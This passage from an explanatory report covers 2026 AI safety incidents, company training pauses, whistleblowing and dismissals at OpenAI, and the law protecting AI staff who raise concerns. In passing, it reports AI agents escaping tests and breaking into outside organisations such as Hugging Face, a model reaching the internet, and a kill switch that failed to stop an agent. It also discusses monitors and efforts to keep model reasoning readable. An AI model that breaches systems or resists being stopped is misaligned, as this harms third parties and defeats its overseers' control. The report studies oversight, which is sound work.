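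| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Failed internal tests | Not from this model | Release | Cancelled | The October launch |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Anthropic | Three breaches | Yes | Outside cyber tests; some training | Several weeks for training | Not public |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic | Security and alignment | No, according to Amodei | Pretraining | At least six weeks | Part of any lead |
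| Muse, 2026 | Meta | Safety and security concerns | A breach, possibly unrelated | Release | Not public | Not public |

### Did oversight work, or did the incidents?

Several of the cases look like successful oversight. OpenAI's staff tested Astra, found that it might be Critical and slowed it down before it harmed anyone. They also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of their own tests. In September a monitor detected a model reaching the internet, and OpenAI started its pause five days before the public heard about the incident. If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic delayed pretraining even though no incident had occurred.

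The timing suggests that the incidents mattered more. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in 2023, but it didn't pause development over safety until its agents had attacked another company. The models of 2024 may not have been dangerous enough to need a pause, but that doesn't explain the lack of one in the spring and early summer of 2026. Claude was breaking into organisations from April, and Anthropic found out only when it went back through its records. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in June and let the test continue. People at both companies had a chance to stop the tests before the harm, but they missed or misjudged the danger.

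Hugging Face, the victim, detected the attack and told the public before OpenAI knew that its own agents had done it, so OpenAI could hardly have handled it quietly. In a partly comparable case, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, and Google disclosed this in September after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. KTVU's timeline of the year's incidents mentions no pause at Google. This could mean that a company reacts less strongly when nobody is watching, but Google may have changed its tests without announcing it, and one comparison isn't enough to tell.

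OpenAI's pause in September began before the incident was public, so publicity can't fully explain it. But the company already had good reason to expect the incident to become public. Reporters were investigating it, members of Congress wanted new restrictions, and its own review was finding more cases. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. The Associated Press connected the September pause with earlier incidents in which those agents had probed American government websites.

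The best explanation is that the attack in July changed how managers responded to warnings. In June OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity and let the test continue. In September a monitor detected a smaller breach, and OpenAI stopped training its best models. The company had better monitoring by then, and its managers had seen what could happen if they ignored a warning. So internal oversight worked in the autumn, but only after a failure had harmed other people and they had made it public. An organisation can learn this way from a break-in, but it may not get the chance after a catastrophe.

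Some critics suspected that the companies were slowing down for commercial reasons. OpenAI was short of computing power in September and temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company short of computing power gives up less by keeping some chips out of training, because it can use them to serve customers. But the shortage was caused by heavy use of Astra, which came out in September, so it can't explain the pauses in July and August.

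Others thought that talk of dangerous models was advertising. Jackson doubts this, because investors had been reacting badly to safety concerns and OpenAI must have noticed. Anthropic's shares did rise about 7% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay.

The pauses were also short. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in summer, though it held back its largest run longer, until 28 August, and then paused for 11 days in September. It said the September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. No competitor is known to have stopped with it. Altman had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals at a company meeting in September, but the companies hadn't agreed on one by early December.

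Agreement would be easier if each company could see what the others were doing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that quickly learn when a rival has stopped can hold back together. OpenAI resumed training 22 days before announcing it, so a competitor that had paused in response would have kept waiting for three weeks after OpenAI restarted. Anthropic's competitors also have to rely on its own statements to know when it starts pretraining.

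In all the 2026 training pauses, managers planned to resume once they had improved the safeguards, and they judged for themselves when the improvements were good enough. No AI company is known to have given up a line of research because it decided it couldn't make the research safe. Amodei promises that Anthropic will stop if it comes to believe it can't build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to find that out in time.

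## What happens when staff at AI companies object?

If an AI company is about to make a serious mistake, its engineers and researchers will probably be the first to know. They may keep quiet, and if they speak up, their managers may ignore them. Several research groups have asked technology workers what happened when they had concerns about their work.

### What technology workers told researchers

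For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations who were trying to make AI systems fairer and more accountable. Many did this on top of their normal jobs. Their employers judged them on products and revenue, so the extra work did little for their careers. Most of the organisations dealt with a problem only after outside pressure, such as bad publicity.

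For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) spoke to about 25 people whose official job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention when everyone else was working towards a launch, and they usually had to persuade one product team at a time. Companies set goals in numbers, and it is hard to put a number on a harm that didn't happen. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships they relied on. Anyone who raised an ethical problem took a personal risk, which was greater for people from marginalised groups.

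In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21. The engineers' concerns ranged from a single bug to whether their industry should exist, and included military work, surveillance, privacy and advertising. Even well-paid engineers often lacked the power to resolve their concerns, and refusing a task was harder for people who couldn't afford to lose the job.

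These studies can't show how often objections fail, because people with bad experiences may be more willing to talk to researchers. Most of the concerns were about fairness, privacy or the use of a product, not catastrophe. Someone who knows how to train a frontier model is much harder to replace than most of the people in these studies, and so might have more influence.

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using company documents, public statements and reports of governance disputes. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" for cases where a company keeps its ethics reviewers but they lose influence over its decisions. The reviewers may have too little time before a launch, have only the power to advise, or share responsibility with so many departments that nobody is accountable for the result. Frimpong concludes that competition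 can weaken reviewers in these ways.

This agrees with the earlier interviews, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Frimpong interviewed no staff and chose four companies that all face intense competition. Because the comparison includes no similar company under less pressure, it can't show that competition caused the problem.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or disclose the agreement itself. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He said he had given up his shares so he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

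OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox published them, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. Altman later said the company had never used them to cancel anyone's shares. The threat could still have kept former employees quiet, and nobody knows how many.

Kokotajlo was one of eight people known for their concerns about safety who left OpenAI within a few months, two of them reportedly dismissed over alleged leaks. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team on controlling superintelligent AI, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The publication Transformer reported that four of the eight appeared not to have signed the 2023 staff letter demanding Altman's return. When the people most likely to object leave, managers will hear fewer objections and could mistake that for agreement.

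In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. All four of the current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The letter made four requests of AI companies:

- not to stop people criticising them over risks;
- to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation;
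- to allow open criticism;
- not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them much, because those laws mostly protect people who report a crime or a broken rule, and much of what worried the signatories was not illegal. OpenAI later published its policy on raising concerns, and California put part of the second request into law in 2025. The fourth request has made the least progress, probably because it would let an employee decide when the company's own procedures had failed.

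### Two warnings about monitoring

In 2026 two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face.

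The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its reporters saw the messages, and OpenAI didn't deny the exchange took place. The two employees said the company added no security measures in response. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that OpenAI takes safety concerns seriously, has internal channels for them, and recognises "a need to move faster".

Later evidence suggests that the employees were right about the monitoring. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that in October OpenAI replayed the records of the attack through its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The replay somewhat overstates how well the new monitors work, because OpenAI built them after learning what the attack looked like. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they had failed to act on the warning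 signs in June.

People outside the company also had trouble getting its attention. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of the same *New York Times* article, reports that in July researchers at Hacktron, a security firm, showed OpenAI a way into its systems. OpenAI's head of security told them it was "pretty sad" that they had gone so far to prove the point. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In November OpenAI more than quadrupled its rewards for reports of critical flaws.

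Five people told Reuters that OpenAI employees had warned managers and the board about weak internal security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*. Employees with access to the company's main code store could read technical details of many projects they did not work on. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls. One of Reuters' sources said an executive moved a quarter of the engineers in one division to security work in August 2026, after the attack and years after the first warnings.

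A warning that managers reject may still matter later, because they will find it harder to claim that nobody could have known. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a court to order changes and take away profits from practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out over a problem every major AI company has found.

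### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Balesni and Korbak had investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside group that examined it. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on written arguments that a system is safe.

All three wanted to preserve the "chain of thought", the written reasoning that many AI models produce before they answer. Engineers read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. In the summer of 2026, people at several companies were discussing designs in which models would do more of this reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. Balesni wrote a proposal for companies to agree not to build such models, and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

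*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by the Hindustan Times, describes what happened next. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. It suspected Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working with METR on the investigation, and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

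OpenAI says the three fired employees broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement printed by The Indian Express (2026), its research leaders described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had said in public, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The company told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It had not approved Signal for work, but said this wasn't the only reason for the firings. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

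OpenAI had good reason to protect its designs, which competitors would pay a lot to see. Anthropic also forbids its staff to share model designs with METR, even though it gives METR wide access. And an employer can't check what somebody has shared in disappearing messages. Twelve days after the dismissals, American prosecutors announced the arrest of another OpenAI engineer, whom they accused of hiding a recorder in an executive meeting room.

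Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety committees on 8 October. They deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI or leaking to The Information, and Greenblatt denies being the publication's source. By their account, Korbak's job was to talk to METR, and OpenAI was still working out its rules for the investigation while he did so. Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents and checked with his managers. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

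None of the three got a written explanation. Korbak said OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Wang said she was told the reason was the executive's email, but a spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct, but OpenAI didn't describe it.

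The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have proof that it can't publish without revealing the secrets it wants to protect. It is also possible that the researchers broke a rule and managers enforced it more harshly because the three had been troublesome. To test this, someone would have to find out how OpenAI treated other staff who used Signal with outsiders but hadn't criticised the company, which OpenAI's records should show.

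OpenAI had a similar dispute earlier, in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had warned that China might steal its technology, over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had shared only a harmless document with three outside researchers. Two similar disputes don't prove a pattern, but OpenAI staff will know about both.

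The dismissals could frighten other employees, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. Korbak said former colleagues told him they were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Wang worried employees would be too scared to tell auditors what was going on. Both have an interest in saying this, but a rule that nobody will explain is hard to follow, and the safest response for employees is to say nothing to outsiders.

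In their letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and spell out how staff may work with safety groups. OpenAI's research leaders agreed with the first two requests, and a memo to staff expressed strong agreement with all the letter's recommendations. The three had feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. It kept METR as one of the four groups it chose in November, though the groups have less access than Altman had promised.

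Twenty Democratic members of Congress wrote to Altman on 29 October, asking him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin reports that they also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November. The lawmakers treated OpenAI's pause on its most capable models as still in force and asked the company to keep it until there was independent oversight. No public reply is known, and OpenAI has stood by the dismissals.

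### Resigning and speaking out

David Robinson spent three years at OpenAI, working for part of that time on safety transparency, then left and published an essay in *The Atlantic*. He argued that the company deals with safety problems only once they appear, which guarantees that some will get through. His examples, according to Tom's Hardware, were the attack on Hugging Face and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear engineers and aviation experts, who build in enough backups that one broken part or one human error doesn't cause a disaster.

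Robinson also wrote that he should have stayed and fought for a change in thinking, but that the company moved too fast for this to be realistic. His view deserves weight because he saw the company from inside, but he is only one former employee, and others may have found managers easier to persuade. OpenAI's new system for stopping models quickly addresses his point about the kill switch, but not his complaint that the company waits for problems to show up.

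Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had a more visible effect. Alarmed by METR's findings about the Hugging Face attack, he resigned days after they came out and warned publicly that some AI researchers thought their products might well wipe out humanity. Politicians took notice, and within about two weeks Amodei and Altman had both called for slower development.

### A letter with 1,386 names

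Staff had been asking for a slowdown before Coxon resigned. In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to help slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Wang, who coined this use of "pacing", counted 1,386 signatories and guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier companies (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). The three dismissed researchers said that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI.

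In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the idea of pacing. Anthropic later postponed training its next model, and both companies agreed to let in outside evaluators. The letter may have helped by showing the executives that many of their staff would support a slowdown. But the attack, METR's report and Coxon's warning all came in the same few months, so nobody can tell how much difference the letter made. The government has not imposed a slowdown.

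The 2023 letter got a result within days because nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. The 2026 signatories were a small minority who asked for a policy change without threatening anything. Even if all of them had resigned, about nine in ten staff would have remained, by Wang's estimate, although some of those who left would have been very hard to replace.

### Objections that changed a decision

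In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. In response, Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it withdrew that promise in February 2025.

The clearest example at OpenAI is GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the *New York Times* report, the company cancelled the model's release because its own researchers had raised security concerns. They were testing the model as part of their job and had results to show, and the decision came two months after the attack on Hugging Face. The two employees who had complained about monitoring, by contrast, were asking for precautions against something that hadn't happened yet.

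Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thinks the record of such pressure is remarkably good for the effort people have put in. He credits this to the many people inside the companies who want to do the right thing, and to managers' fear of losing talented staff who decide that they work for the bad guys. The case of OpenAI's exit agreements supports his view, since the company abandoned them within days of the first reports. But changing a contract with former staff was a much smaller concession than delaying a model would be, and there are very few known cases of managers delaying a model because of a staff member's worry alone, without an incident or failed test.

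### Concerns that never become public

Any list of known cases is probably misleading, because staff have little reason to tell a journalist about a problem their manager fixed. The public mostly hears from people who lost the argument, quit or were dismissed.

Suppose employees raise 100 serious concerns, and managers resolve 80 and reject 20. If half of the rejected concerns reach the press but only one in 40 of the resolved ones, the public will hear of ten rejected concerns and two resolved ones. Managers will appear to reject 83% of concerns, when they actually reject 20%.

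The error can also go in the opposite direction, because some disagreements stay hidden. Some people never raise a concern because they expect to be ignored or punished, and others raise one, lose and keep quiet to protect their careers. OpenAI's old exit agreements would have hidden some of these cases. Companies also choose which incidents to disclose. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the October dismissals showed that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about them.

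Companies could fix much of this by publishing how many safety concerns staff raised each year, what managers did about them and how long that took. An outside evaluator could check a random sample and ask the staff who raised those concerns whether they agreed with the company's account. A low total could mean that staff were afraid to report problems, as in Edmondson's hospital units.

### What the law protects

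Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has barred companies from punishing some AI staff for reporting that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report such dangers, send monthly updates to whoever made the report, and tell the company's directors about the reports.

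An employee who sues has to show that their report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons without the report. This could help an employee in a dispute like the one at OpenAI, because the company would have to produce its evidence.

The protection is narrow, though. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who came across a danger might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of broken laws. It also protects only reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with the power to deal with the problem. And a company can carry on despite a warning, as long as it doesn't punish anyone for giving it.

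The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026, and it can protect people who go to the press if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. British law, which applies to Google DeepMind's staff in London, protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 that would protect AI whistleblowers nationwide.

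A different federal law could weaken California's protection for whistleblowers. Wiblin criticises Anthropic for quietly promoting a draft bill that would override most of the main state laws on AI, including California's. The effect would depend on the bill's final wording.

None of the American protections clearly covers an employee who takes a concern to an outside safety group such as METR. Staff who want to be sure of legal protection have to go to their managers or the government, even when an outside group understands the danger better than either.
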